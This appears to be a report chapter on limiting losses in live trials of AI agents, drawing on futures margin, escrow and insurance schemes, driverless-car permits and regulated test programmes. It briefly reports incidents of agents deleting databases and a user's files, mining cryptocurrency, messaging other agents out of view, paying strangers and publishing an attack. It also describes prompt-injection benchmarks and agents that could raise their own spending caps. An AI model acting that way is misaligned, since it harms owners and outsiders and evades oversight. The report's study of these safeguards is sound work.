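A futures trader's debt changes with the price every day, so a single payment into escrow would not cover it. Exchanges use a clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers and guarantees their trades. It collects initial margin, a deposit meant to cover the likely loss while it closes the position of a trader who defaults. It also settles gains and losses at least once a day, so debts cannot build up for weeks. Most traders deal with it through a broker, who collects the money from them.

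Suppose an agent buys one natural gas contract, which gains or loses $100 for each one-cent move in the price. The agent's owner deposits $4,000, and the broker requires the account to hold at least $3,000. The price falls by 15 cents, so $1,500 leaves the account to pay traders on the other side. The remaining $2,500 is below the minimum, so the broker issues a margin call, which is a demand for the $1,500 needed to restore the original deposit.

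If the owner doesn't meet the margin call, the broker closes the position. But if the price drops another 30 cents first, the contract loses $3,000 and the owner owes $500. Refusing to add money to the funded balance therefore doesn't guarantee that the loss stops at that balance.

If the customer cannot pay, the broker must. If the broker also fails, the clearing house typically uses the broker's deposits first, then some of its own money, and then a default fund to which all its members have contributed, so careful members can end up paying for a careless one. Large clearing houses usually plan for the failure of their one or two biggest members. A similar fund for AI agents could therefore run out if many agents on the same model failed together.

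### When the agent must spend the money first

Escrow can protect an agent's fee but not the money the agent needs to do the job. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Andy, who wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars for a $2 fee. The fee can stay in escrow, but the agent needs the $10 before anyone can check the result.

They propose adding an underwriter, who promises to compensate Andy if the agent fails in a way the agreement covers. In their example, Andy pays a premium of $0.20 and the agent's operator deposits $1. If the policy covers the full $10 and the underwriter keeps the deposit after a failure, each total loss costs the underwriter $9. The underwriter would break even, before expenses, if one job in 45 ended in a total loss. The standard leaves the pricing to underwriters, who would have little evidence about a newly released model.

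When Andy uses an assistant agent, the assistant and either Andy or the underwriter must approve the release of the $10. The assistant and the underwriter can therefore release the money without Andy's approval. An organiser who wants a person to check each payment would need a stricter rule.

### Deposits forfeited on a breach

An operator can also put up money that it loses if its agent breaks the agreement. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), the deposit goes into escrow before work starts, and software treats the job as successful unless the client challenges it within a set period. To challenge it, the client must match the deposit. A panel of people or AI agents settles disputes that software cannot. This avoids paying a judge for every job, but bad work goes unpunished if nobody checks it.

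Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, calculate when checking is worthwhile. In their system, called Recourse, a customer who claims against an operator's deposit also posts a bond, and anyone can dispute the claim by posting another. A challenger's expected gain is

p × b − (1 − p) × d − c

where p is the chance of winning, b is the claimant's bond, d is the challenger's bond and c is the cost of investigating. With two $100 bonds and a $10 investigation, a challenge pays if the chance of winning is above 55%. With two $10 bonds, even a challenger who is certain to win only breaks even. False claims in a small trial may therefore go unchallenged unless the organiser pays someone to check them.

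Recourse first tries to repair the damage, for example by restoring a deleted database from a backup, and then pays for any damage that remains. It covers only harm that both sides can measure and limit in advance. It excludes data leaks, damaged reputations and irreversible transfers, so it would not compensate for a settled cryptocurrency payment to the wrong person.

In simulations, Recourse cut uncompensated harm by about half compared with permission checks and local repairs alone. Ordinary escrow run by a central company did equally well. The advantage of Recourse's blockchain is that no single company controls the money.

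Much of the improvement also came from refusing risky actions. In one test, uncompensated harm fell from 5,000 units to 2,470. The system prevented 1,332 units of harm by allowing fewer actions, and payouts covered the other 1,198.

Losses rose about fivefold when nobody challenged inflated claims. When challengers colluded, the system wrongly rejected 58% of claims. A deposit ten times the maximum payout covered up to eight simultaneous failures but ran short at 16.

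### Verifiable agent insurance

Hua and colleagues, who did not write *Quantifying Trust*, built their signed logs as part of a system called verifiable agent insurance. An operator registers a promise as a program that can check the agent's records. For instance, the operator may promise that the agent will email only people on a fixed list, and that a breach will trigger a payment of 0.1 ether from a reserve of 1 ether. A smart contract holds the reserve and a digital fingerprint of the program, so the operator cannot quietly change the promise later.

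The five ready-made types of rule cover permission for destructive actions, the permitted scope of actions, payments, recipients, and limits on how often or how much an agent acts. The logging software signs a record before and after each tool call, which prevents the operator from running a call and leaving it out of the log. By default, it publishes a fingerprint of the log every ten records or 30 seconds.

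A user who suspects a breach posts a bond and files a claim. The operator has three days to send the records to an independent verifier, which runs the registered rule on them. If the rule was broken, or if the records are missing or altered, the user receives the payout and gets the bond back. Otherwise the operator keeps the bond. Each promise can pay out only once per session.

The team tested the process with 16 claims on a live blockchain, where recording a session cost less than one cent. Using the agents' existing records, the process caught 93% of successful attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions, but only 18% of runs with violations in a customer-service benchmark. Structured records of customers' permissions raised the customer-service figure to 60%. The AgentDojo figure is probably too high, because one promise banned the exact phishing link used in an attack,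 and a real operator would not know that link beforehand.

False alarms would cost innocent operators money. In one test, a user asked an agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address in his request. The system counted the email as a breach because her address was not on the structured list of recipients.

Hua and colleagues also considered how the system might have judged nine real incidents:

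| Incident | Could the system have judged it? |
|---|---|
| Replit's coding agent deleted a company's database | Yes, if the operator had listed the database tool as destructive |
| An agent deleted a Meta safety director's emails | Yes, if it used a dedicated deletion tool and the log recorded her permissions |
| An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol wiped a user's home folder | Only whether the user approved the command, not which files it would delete |
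| Alibaba's ROME agent opened an outside connection and mined cryptocurrency | The connection, if a tool recorded its destination, but not mining hidden inside a command |
| OpenAI agents exchanged messages through a software repository | Only with a rule that limited the repository to downloads |
| Bankrbot and Lobstar Wilde sent large sums to strangers | Yes, with a payment cap or a list of approved recipients |
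| An OpenAI agent uploaded a workbook to a public website | Only if the log recorded where the file went |
| An agent published an attack on a software maintainer | No, because a program cannot decide whether an article is defamatory |

These judgements were made afterwards, and most assume that the operator had chosen the right promise and recorded the right data. The payout is also fixed in advance, so even after a correct verdict, a user who lost $150,000 would receive only 0.1 ether under the example promise.

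A user may trick the agent into a breach and collect a payout from the reserve, which the designers accept because an agent should resist such tricks. But an operator that knows how to trigger a breach could do the same in its own sessions and empty the reserve before real victims file claims.

### Commercial insurance and harm to outsiders

Escrow and deposits mainly protect the people named in the agreement. If a shopping agent sends false invoices to strangers, the strangers have no claim on the money held for its seller. Verifiable agent insurance also pays only registered participants in the session, so the software maintainer in the table could not have claimed even if a program had been able to judge the article.

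In November 2026 the US insurer Cowbell launched a liability policy for small and medium-sized firms that use AI agents. Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, reports that it covers the firm's own losses and claims by third parties. The triggers include an agent exceeding its authority, acting without required approval, giving inaccurate output or being manipulated by an attacker. This cover is much broader than a promise that a program can check, but people have to assess the claims. Cowbell sells the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, which generally means that state guarantee funds would not pay claims if the insurer failed.

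An owner's existing insurance may not cover their agents. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that exclusions for AI are spreading through standard business insurance. Cyber insurers are also unsure whether an autonomous agent fits their definition of an attacker and who is liable for what it does, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026). The start-up Harbor has raised $10 million to monitor companies' agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

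A trial's organiser may recover little by suing the model's developer. Hua and colleagues note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms capped liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. For a firm paying $200 a month, the cap would be $2,400. The organiser should therefore ask an insurer to confirm in writing which of the agent's actions it covers, and count the deductible and any loss above the policy's limit as part of the exposure.

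## California's permits for driverless cars

California allows driverless cars onto public roads in stages to limit the danger before anyone gets hurt, since insurance can repay stolen money but cannot undo an injury. A company must test its cars first with a person ready to take over, then without one, before it can open a commercial service. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits and adopted a new version of the rules on 28 April 2026. Regulators are now trying similar stages for AI in medicine and finance.

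### From a safety driver to paying passengers

Before using public roads, a company must test its cars under controlled conditions that resemble the roads where it plans to drive them. It then applies for a permit to test with a safety driver, who sits in the driver's seat, watches the road and can take over at any moment. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires the company to show that it could pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or its own funds, and to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk. Members of the public may ride along, but the company cannot charge them.

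Before a company can test without a safety driver, its cars must drive themselves for at least 50,000 miles with a safety driver on board. Those miles must cover the car's operating domain, meaning the roads, places, hours, speeds and weather in which it can drive itself. The company tells local authorities which roads it will use, when, and with how many cars. Its remote staff must be able to stop a car and must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. If emergency officials close off an area, the company has two minutes to order its cars to leave or avoid it.

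To run a commercial service, which the DMV calls deployment, a company's cars must drive another 50,000 miles, this time without a safety driver. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires the company to certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside their operating domain, and to declare any conditions they cannot handle reliably. The 2025 version of the article, which marks the changes from the old rules, gives snow, fog, black ice, wet roads and construction zones as examples. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each stage instead of 50,000, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

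In addition to these permits, a robotaxi company needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. In August 2023 the commission voted 3 to 1 to let Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and Cruise, then owned by General Motors, charge for driverless rides in San Francisco (Fortune, 2023). *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (San Francisco City Attorney, 2023) describes the powers of the DMV and the commission as overlapping. The city had asked the commission to set safety requirements before letting the companies expand.

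| Permit for a driverless car | Miles needed first | Safety driver | Fares | Mileage reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | None on public roads | Yes | No | Monthly |
| Driverless testing | 50,000 with a safety driver | No | No | Monthly |
| Deployment | 50,000 without a safety driver | No | With the commission's permission | Quarterly |

A permit covers only the approved operating domain. A company has to apply again before it adds a type of road or an area, changes its hours, drops a restriction, or raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. To expand a driverless testing permit, it must first go back to testing with a safety driver for at least 25,000 miles.

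A company must give each test car's software version when it applies, but the list of changes that need approval does not include software updates. A car can drive quite differently after an update, even on the same roads at the same speed. ESMA's guidance on retrained trading algorithms is stricter.

### What companies report

Companies must send the California DMV the full crash reports they file with the federal government. During testing, they also report their monthly mileage and any driverless cars that got stuck in a traffic lane and needed someone to drive or retrieve them. The DMV also requires a monthly list of occasions when a safety driver took over because of a system failure. This list replaces the older "disengagement" reports, and it must include a failure even if a simulation predicts that no crash would have followed. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty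 deployment* (2026) notes that the exact duties depend on the permit and on whether the car needs a driver.

Hard braking is a newer measure. On roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour, a company must report each time a car in testing slows by about 7 miles per hour or more while braking sharply for at least half a second. The company must also report what the car identified as the reason for braking, and one possible answer is "no recognized object". A car that often brakes for nothing has a fault, and these reports can reveal it before it causes a rear-end collision.

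Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent.

### The Cruise crash

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk and knocked the person into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath and travelled about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. California DMV (2023) concluded that this movement increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it.

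Pulling over is usually the safe thing to do after a crash, but here it added to the danger because the robotaxi's software did not account for the person under the car. A kill switch can also add risk, though less seriously, when it leaves a trader holding half of a hedge.

Cruise met the DMV and the highway patrol the next day. According to the DMV, the video it saw at the meeting ended at the first stop, and nobody from Cruise disclosed that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another agency, which Bloomberg News identifies as the federal road-safety regulator, and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise disputed this account. *Cruise shuts down self-driving cars due to California safety concerns* quotes a spokesperson as saying the company had shared the material "proactively and swiftly".

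On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date and left the permit for testing with a safety driver in place, so Cruise was back at the first stage. The crash had happened under the deployment permit, but the DMV reasoned that Cruise's test cars might respond to a pedestrian in the same way. In its order on the deployment permit, the DMV also accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise then grounded its driverless fleet nationwide.

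Staged permission depends on honest reporting, because most of the evidence comes from the company that wants to reach the next stage. A company that hides its worst incident can look more ready than one that reports everything. If the other agency had not mentioned the second movement, the DMV might have kept believing that the robotaxi had braked, stopped and not moved again. Even with the other agency's help, the suspension came 22 days after the crash.

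The 2026 rules reduce the California DMV's dependence on companies for safety information but do not remove it. The DMV can suspend a deployment permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information, and it can demand details of an incident after a credible report from the public or another agency. Police notices also provide information, but after a traffic stop the officer leaves the notice in the car and the company forwards it to the DMV.

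Each car must store its sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep that data for three years. But the part missing from Cruise's account came after the collision. The DMV can ask for later footage, but the recording rule does not guarantee that the car has saved it. The organiser of an AI agent trial should keep the log running after something goes wrong, because the agent's attempt to fix a mistake may do more harm than the mistake itself.

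### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Fortune reported in November that, by the company's own analysis, they had been involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

So large a gap is unlikely to be due to chance. At the US average of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, human drivers would cause about 208 injuries over that distance, and an 82% reduction would leave about 37. Waymo compares crashes rather than injuries and uses a different benchmark, so its counts will differ from these. The benchmark is a bigger concern than chance, because Waymo itself chose which human drivers and roads to count as comparable, and the result depends on that choice.

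Despite this record, Waymo lost part of its permission. On 5 November 2026 three of its cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident on Highway 280, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in California. The restriction applies to both the deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), but the cars can still use city streets.

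Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, quotes the DMV's complaint about "recurring incursions" into construction zones, which had continued despite earlier corrective action. Waymo said nobody was hurt on Highway 101 and no car collided with anything. The DMV could act without an injury because it defines an imminent hazard as a condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the cars keep running while it investigates. Without an imminent hazard, it would normally have to give 30 days' notice before restricting a deployment permit.

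Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that they had been available in five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that this was the company's second freeway pause of the year. The California restriction stays in force until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026) and gives the DMV data showing how it did so.

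Waymo's cars could still have a dangerous fault on freeways despite an 82% reduction in injury crashes. The figure is an average over all the roads the cars use, and it excludes cases where a car drives into a closure without hitting anyone.

The freeway ban is an example of withdrawing part of a permission. Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can limit the number of cars, the area, the hours or the weather in which they drive, or require a person in the car. A regulator can use a partial restriction sooner than a full suspension because it does less harm to passengers and the company if the safety concern proves unfounded. The cars also keep producing data on the roads where they still run.

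Partial withdrawal works only if the fault is confined to the part withdrawn. In 2023 the DMV feared that a fault in Cruise's commercial cars would also affect its test cars, so it suspended both permits. It let Waymo's city service continue, although city streets also have construction zones and the same software drives there. Lower speeds are one reason to accept that risk, but the DMV would need to watch for incursions into construction zones on city streets as well.

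### What a clean record proves

Suppose a car, or an AI agent, completes n trials without a failure. Its true failure rate might still be above zero, because a system that fails once in 1,000 trials will often get through 100 of them without trouble. If the chance of failure in each trial is p, and one trial does not affect another, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the largest p for which such a run would still happen 5% of the time:

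(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. The same calculation applies to an AI agent's payments as to a car's miles.

Kalra and Paddock used the exact version of this formula in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, 3/n has to equal 1.09 divided by 100 million, so n is about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

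Driving that far shows only that the death rate is no higher than the human one. Measuring the rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot establish safety with respect to deaths, and recommended rules that can change with the technology.

Testing for more common harms takes far less driving. The human rates in this table come from Kalra and Paddock, and the other two columns follow from the 3/n rule.

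| Harm | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed to match it | Highest rate still possible after 50,000 failure-free miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 5,500 times the human rate |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 78 times the human rate |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 32 times the human rate |

Driving the 50,000 miles California requires is therefore weak evidence about injuries, even if nothing goes wrong. A car could be dozens of times as dangerous as a human driver and still pass. The driving can expose gross faults, and the DMV gets reports of hard braking and system failures, which are common enough to be informative over that distance. Most of the remaining evidence has to come from the safety case.

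Waymo's 270 million miles are close to RAND's 275 million, but RAND's figure is for a record with no deaths. With one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. The formula also treats every mile as a test of the same car under the same conditions. Waymo has changed its software and its routes, so its early miles are weaker evidence about its present cars than its recent miles are. Similarly, a long record on city streets is little evidence of how the cars will handle a freeway closure at night.

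### What an operating domain limits

An operating domain limits where and when a car can hurt someone. A ban on freeways keeps the car away from high-speed traffic, and a car at 65 miles per hour has nearly five times as much kinetic energy as one at 30. But the ban may also move some of the danger elsewhere, because a robotaxi that can't take the freeway to the airport has to use city streets, which have more pedestrians and junctions.

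Some boundaries are also much easier to enforce than others. Ordinary mapping software can keep a car off freeways because their locations are already mapped. A rule against entering construction zones depends on the car recognising one. If the car mistakes a closure for an open lane, the same error causes it to drive badly and break the rule. Payment permissions have the same weakness when a rule depends on the agent's own judgement.

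A limit on fleet size reduces the expected number of injuries but does not set a maximum, because even a small fleet's first crash could kill someone. Suppose 50 cars each drive 200 miles a day, or 10,000 miles in total. At the human rate of 77 injuries per 100 million miles, they would cause one injury about every 130 days. If they were ten times as dangerous, they would cause one every 13 days, and in the 22 days it took to suspend Cruise they would injure one or two people on average. Halving the fleet would halve that average.

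A funded balance caps an agent's mistaken payments, but setting money aside can't cap the injuries a driverless car causes. The $5 million guarantee is the minimum a testing company must be able to pay, and a court can award more. It covers the whole company rather than each car or crash, so several serious injuries could exhaust it.

AI agents that handle only money can also cause this kind of harm. An agent with a $50 spending cap could order the wrong medicine for its owner, and the cap would not limit the injury.

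## Live tests run under a regulator: Britain, Utah and the European Union

Some regulators of finance and medicine now oversee tests of AI on real customers and patients, much as California does with driverless cars. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) works with firms that are testing AI in their own services. Utah lets an AI prescribe acne treatments while doctors gradually check less of its work. The European Union's AI Act sets conditions for real-world tests. Neither the FCA nor the AI Act sets a general limit on how much money a test can put at risk.

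### Joining AI Live Testing

The FCA's AI Live Testing scheme is for firms that have a working prototype and plan to launch it within a few months. Its *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* require an applicant to sell financial products or supply AI models that matter to financial markets. The AI must also perform a function that is important to financial services, so a tool for the firm's own marketing may not qualify. If the work needs the FCA's permission, the firm should normally have it already.

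Before joining, the firm must have identified the risks specific to its AI and run some tests. It must also be able to show how it would test for those risks with real customers. Firms at an earlier stage can use another FCA service, the Supercharged Sandbox, which offers computing power and synthetic data.

An FCA panel picks the participants and tries to include both large and small firms. Because it favours mature projects and firms willing to share their findings, the results may look better than those of a typical firm that launches an AI product on its own.

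### What happens in a test

The test has three phases. In the first, the firm discusses its system with the FCA and Advai, a London company that specialises in AI testing. They cover what the AI is for, who oversees it, how it could harm customers, and what the firm would do if it did. In the second phase, they examine the firm's planned tests, safeguards and monitoring, and judge how well these address the risks. In the third phase, the firm runs the system with real customers, monitors it against the risks and measures chosen earlier, and assesses the findings with the regulator.

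Suppose a bank wants to test an agent that pays household bills. In the first phase, the bank might identify duplicate payments, payments to fraudsters and missed bills as the main risks. In the second, it would explain how it planned to detect each one, for example by matching every payment to an invoice. It would then count these errors among real customers.

Choosing the measures beforehand makes it harder for the bank to pick flattering ones later, but the bank could still miss a harm that nobody listed. For example, if it measured only mistaken payments, it would not notice an agent that billed strangers, as Bottleneck Labs' Qwen agent did.

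Advai says part of its job is to find out which testing methods work and spread them (Advai, 2025). Its staff sign confidentiality agreements and use FCA laptops. Each participating firm still runs its own live test, and the terms provide only that the FCA "may ask" for monitoring information. The FCA could therefore depend on the firm's own account of what went wrong, as California's regulator did after the Cruise crash.

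The FCA can suspend or end a firm's participation at any time. Each place in the scheme covers one use of AI, and a firm must discuss any material change to that use with the FCA. Removing a firm from the scheme would not necessarily take its AI off the market, because a firm with the right permissions can launch AI products without joining. The FCA might have to use its ordinary powers over the firm to stop the product.

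The FCA may give participants individual guidance, or waive or modify rules for them. The scheme is not an audit, and the FCA does not certify the systems.

The terms do not limit the number of customers, the number of payments or the amount of money in a test, and they leave safeguards to be decided case by case. Even if a bank capped each customer's loss at £200, the total at risk would grow with the number of customers, from up to £100,000 with 500 customers to up to £10 million with 50,000.

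### The second cohort

The first group joined in October 2025, according to Towers (2026). The FCA lists seven firms, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander, and says many of their projects involved retail customers, for example by helping them resolve debts or giving them financial advice.

Eight more firms began testing in April 2026: Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Palindrome, Scottish Widows and UBS. The FCA (2026) says their projects include agentic payments, support for investment decisions, information about credit scores, and checks for money laundering. It does not say which firm is testing agentic payments.

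In January the FCA expected to publish its evaluation towards the end of 2026. It now plans to finish testing by the end of the year and publish in the first quarter of 2027. Outsiders don't yet know how many customers took part, how much money the agents handled, how often they made mistakes, or whether the FCA stopped any test.

Even a detailed evaluation may contain little evidence about payment agents, because eight firms are testing at least five different uses of AI and perhaps only one or two are testing payments. Payment agents' error rates can't sensibly be averaged with those of a system that looks for money laundering. Anyone planning a similar trial would most want to know how many payments the agents made, how many were wrong, and how long the firm took to notice the errors.

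The FCA's *AI Live Testing* (2025) says the evaluation will also judge whether the scheme met its objectives, one of which is to give firms "the confidence to deploy AI systems". The scheme could meet that objective without showing that customers were safer. The FCA may make the scheme permanent, depending partly on industry feedback.

### What the FCA expects of AI agents

Britain has no financial rules specific to AI, and firms have found it hard to tell how the existing rules apply to it. A parliamentary committee therefore asked the regulator, the FCA, for practical guidance by the end of 2026. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, contains examples of good and poor practice, drawn partly from AI Live Testing.

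The guidance covers who is accountable for the AI, how well a firm can cope with disruption, and how it treats customers, especially vulnerable ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The lawyers expect closer supervision and advise firms to compare each use of AI with the FCA's examples. The regulator has also said that AI agents need clear limits to protect consumers, O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*.

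The Consumer Duty already requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm. A firm could hardly claim that it couldn't have foreseen a dishonest seller tricking a payment agent, since most of the models in Chen and colleagues' benchmark fell for at least one such trap.

On 24 November the FCA added a page about agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), firms must understand how much autonomy an agent has, what risks it creates, and which controls they need "in real time and in stress situations". Reviewing payments once a day would fit that standard poorly, because an agent that can make ten payments an hour could make 240 between reviews.

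The FCA's separate guidance for consumers describes several ways to control an agent, including approving each transaction and letting the agent act within preset limits. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA also encourages people to check what protection they have if a transaction goes wrong.

Banks and shops also have to prepare for customers who send agents to deal with them. The FCA wants firms to work out how they will recognise an agent, check what the customer has allowed it to do, and help the customer if something goes wrong. It also asks them to consider whether to accept payments that an agent orders or makes from a wallet it controls. The FCA leaves that decision to the firms, so the organiser of a British trial should ask the bank beforehand whether it will accept them.

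### Who needs authorisation

Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, writes that a company may need the FCA's authorisation once its agent goes beyond giving information and starts to move money, arrange loans or make investment decisions. But Albu's list of activities that may need authorisation also includes financial advice, financial promotions and some information services, so a company could need it even if its agent never touches a customer's money.

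The law regulates a business according to what its agent does, even if the business calls itself a "technology provider". A product can also come to need authorisation after its launch. For example, a budgeting app might start by explaining how mortgages work. If its developer later connects a payment tool, which may take an afternoon, the company could begin providing a regulated service.

The FCA's page concerns products for consumers. Someone who tests an agent with only their own money is in a different position from a start-up that invites 50 customers to try one. Even if the start-up caps each customer's balance at £20, it should check whether it needs authorisation, because it may still be providing a payment service.

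The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement by the FCA and Britain's competition, data protection and communications regulators, covers how existing law applies to personal AI agents. The FCA also plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms and policymakers, but has not set a date.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah's pilot has more definite stages. Since 5 October 2026, an AI from the company Nolla Health has been able to prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Becker's Hospital Review describes how supervision changes in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026):

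| Patients | What a physician checks | What can happen after a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, before the patient gets it | The physician can stop it |
| Up to the 500th | Every decision, afterwards | The patient may already be using the treatment |
| After the 500th | A weekly sample | The physician may never see it |

These counts are weak evidence for relaxing the checks. By the 3/n rule, 100 prescriptions without a serious mistake are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, about 12 of the next 400 patients would receive a wrong prescription before a physician looked at it. No serious mistakes in all 500 would lower the upper bound to about 0.6%.

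Whether 0.6% is acceptable depends on the mistake. If the AI picks a cream that doesn't work, the patient loses some time and money. A harmful reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 would probably not appear among the first 500, since the chance of seeing even one case is about 5%.

The number of patients also matters less than what happened to them. If the physician had to correct ten of the first 100 prescriptions, it would make no sense to reduce supervision for the 101st patient. Each step needs a maximum error rate as well as a patient count, and enough time for problems to emerge, because a busy service could treat 100 patients before the first came back with a skin reaction.

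Even a physician who approved every prescription would miss some errors. For example, doctors advise against certain acne creams during pregnancy. If a patient leaves a pregnancy off the form and the physician sees only the form, neither the physician nor the AI will know about it. Following up with some patients would reveal more of these cases than checking more forms.

The weekly sample could take a long time to expose a fault. If the AI wrote 200 prescriptions a week, two of them wrong, and a physician checked 20 at random, the sample would include an error in only about one week in five. On average, the physician would first see an error after about five weeks, and by then about ten patients would have received a wrong prescription. The physician could find the fault sooner by also checking the most unusual cases.

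The short list of treatments probably protects patients more than the counts do. From the first patient, it limits the harm a single prescription can do, much as a cap on each payment limits the loss from one transaction. The short list also makes the acne results a poor basis for letting the AI prescribe stronger drugs.

### Article 60 of the EU AI Act

Article 60 of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) covers tests of "high-risk" AI systems in real conditions before they go on the market. It applies only outside the official sandboxes, where national authorities supervise AI development. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who gets a loan and choosing between job applicants. Ordinary shopping and share trading are not on the list, so Article 60 would not cover most of the agents in the trials described earlier. An agent such as Mona, which ran the café in Stockholm,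 could fall under the high-risk rules if it filtered job applications.

Under the Act's original timetable, Article 60 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main duties for high-risk systems, but not Article 60. The EU has been revising the Act, so it is worth checking the current text before planning a test.

The company that develops the system must send a testing plan to the national authority. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the plan generally counts as approved, although national law can require explicit permission. The main conditions are:

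- **Consent.** People who take part must agree beforehand, after learning the test's purpose, its expected length and their rights. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. There is a narrow exception for law enforcement.
- **Time.** The test can last no longer than it needs to, and at most six months. The company can extend it by up to six more months if it notifies the authority and explains why.
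- **Reversibility.** It must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.
- **Liability.** The company is liable under existing EU and national law for damage it causes during the test.

Consent protects participants better than outsiders. A job applicant could refuse to let an AI agent assess the application, but a supplier who received confused emails from the same agent would probably not count as a participant. Willison's objection to the Stockholm café was about people like the supplier.

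Reversing a decision may also leave some of the harm in place. If an AI refuses a mortgage, the bank can overturn the refusal the next day, but the applicant will still lose the house if the seller has already accepted another offer. For an agent that makes payments, a card purchase with a refund period would fit the condition much better than a cryptocurrency transfer.

After a serious incident, the company must report it and immediately reduce the danger or, failing that, suspend the test. Article 60 does not require the company to set aside money for compensation, so on this point it protects victims less than California's $5 million requirement for driverless-car tests. If a small start-up caused more damage than it could pay for, the people it harmed would recover little of what it owed them.

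### What each regime caps

| Regime | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI Live Testing | One agreed use of AI, for about six months | The number of customers and the money at risk, unless the safeguards for that test limit them |
| Utah's pilot | One condition, a short list of treatments, and the number of patients before each reduction in checks | Mistakes outside the weekly sample |
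| Article 60 | Time, and decisions that nobody can reverse | The number of people and the money at risk |

The time limits suit systems that work slowly and make decisions people can review, but they do little to contain a fast agent. At ten payments an hour, an agent could make about 44,000 payments of £50 in six months, or £2.2 million in total. To cap total spending, a regulator would have to limit both the balance behind each agent and the number of customers. If 200 customers each had an agent with a £50 balance, the agents could directly spend no more than £10,000 in total, provided nobody topped up the accounts.

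## Which limits carry over to AI agents, and which agents could get round them

Banks, exchanges and regulators designed most of these limits for people, or for software that followed only rules people had written. Each therefore assumes something about the trader, such as a known identity or a pace slow enough for someone to notice a fault. AI agents often meet these assumptions only if their owners add controls.

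| Measure | What it bounds | What it assumes about the trader | Does an AI agent meet that assumption? | What must be added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funded balance | Money that leaves the account | It cannot borrow, top up the account or run up debts elsewhere | Only if its tools rule these out | A ban on borrowing, and control over what it can agree to |
| Spending cap | Each payment, or the total per period | It cannot raise the cap | Not reliably | A way of changing the cap that the agent cannot reach, and a limit on the overall total |
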